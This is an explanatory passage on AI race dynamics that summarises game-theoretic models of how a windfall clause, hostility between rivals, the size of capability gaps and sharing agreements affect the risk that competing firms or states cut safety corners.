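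The 2021 paper *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Paolo Bova, Jonas Müller and Benjamin Harack, works out when firms would accept something similar. Under this clause, the winner of the 2013 model's race gives a share τ (the Greek letter tau) of its profits to good causes, not to its rivals. Let d measure how bad a firm finds such a donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies the value of the prize by 1 − τd, and it multiplies enmity by

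(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

Enmity falls because winning and losing become more alike, so firms give up less safety to win.

In an example with two firms, enmity is 0.5, µ is 2 and d is 0.2, and the firms learn each other's capabilities after they sign a clause pledging some or all of their windfall. Without a clause, the risk is 23% and each firm's average payoff is 0.58. Pledging half the windfall lowers the risk to 13% and raises the payoff to 0.67, while pledging all of it lowers the risk to zero and raises the payoff to 0.80. The firms would accept the full pledge at any d up to about 0.42.

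With five firms instead of two, the race is more dangerous, so firms have more to gain from safety and the limit on d rises to about 0.67. Each firm would then prefer a full pledge even if it disliked the donations more than a rival's victory. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' terms, races with many firms most need a change of incentives, and may also be where firms can most easily agree on one.

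A leader may still sign a pledge after the firms know who is ahead. If it would otherwise choose a safety level of 60% and d is 0.2, a pledge of about 45% lets it take full precautions and raises its payoff from 0.60 to 0.91. A leader far enough ahead to take full precautions without a pledge has nothing to gain from one and would refuse.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. The paper calls an early clause credible because firms usually wouldn't want to abandon it when they learn their positions in the race. But the winner may still refuse to pay, because once its AI has succeeded safely, the danger is over and it does better by keeping the money. The paper acknowledges that the winner might even be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Firms that expect the winner not to pay would ignore the clause during the race, so it would make nobody safer.

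Advance arrangements for sharing the gains could matter most near the end of a race. RAND finds that detection deters cheating less when rivals think AGI is close, because little time remains to punish it. At that point, only arrangements tied to what happens after AGI may still deter cheating. RAND advises states to develop these arrangements early, while the threat of punishment can still support them.

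### Hostility and the gap between rivals

Prize-sharing works by making defeat less harmful, and the harm from defeat also determines whether a close race is dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, 2022) studies this with a model of two states that gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. By waiting, a state may learn how to deploy safely, but its rival may win in the meantime.

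When a weak or moderately hostile laggard holds back from deploying, as described earlier, catching up raises the risk because both states then have something worth deploying. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard gambles on technology it barely understands. In that case, catching up lowers the risk because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If hostility is low enough, neither state deploys until it can do so safely.

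These results hold only if deploying the newest technology is risky enough to make an equal rival hesitate, but not so risky that a desperate laggard won't try it. Deploying a well-understood version must also carry little risk. When there are several equilibria, the results cover only the safest one, so real rivals could do worse.

The number of states also affects the risk. In versions of the model with three states and intermediate hostility, the race can be safest when two states lead and one lags. Helping a laggard or holding back a leader could therefore reduce the risk or increase it, and the authors suggest that lowering hostility may be a better policy. In their model, greater hostility never makes a disaster less likely.

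A leader can also offer to share other discoveries with a laggard if the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, as *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes. The agreement can sometimes be self-enforcing, since each side loses something valuable by breaking it. When the rewards of leadership are high, the agreement works only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate.
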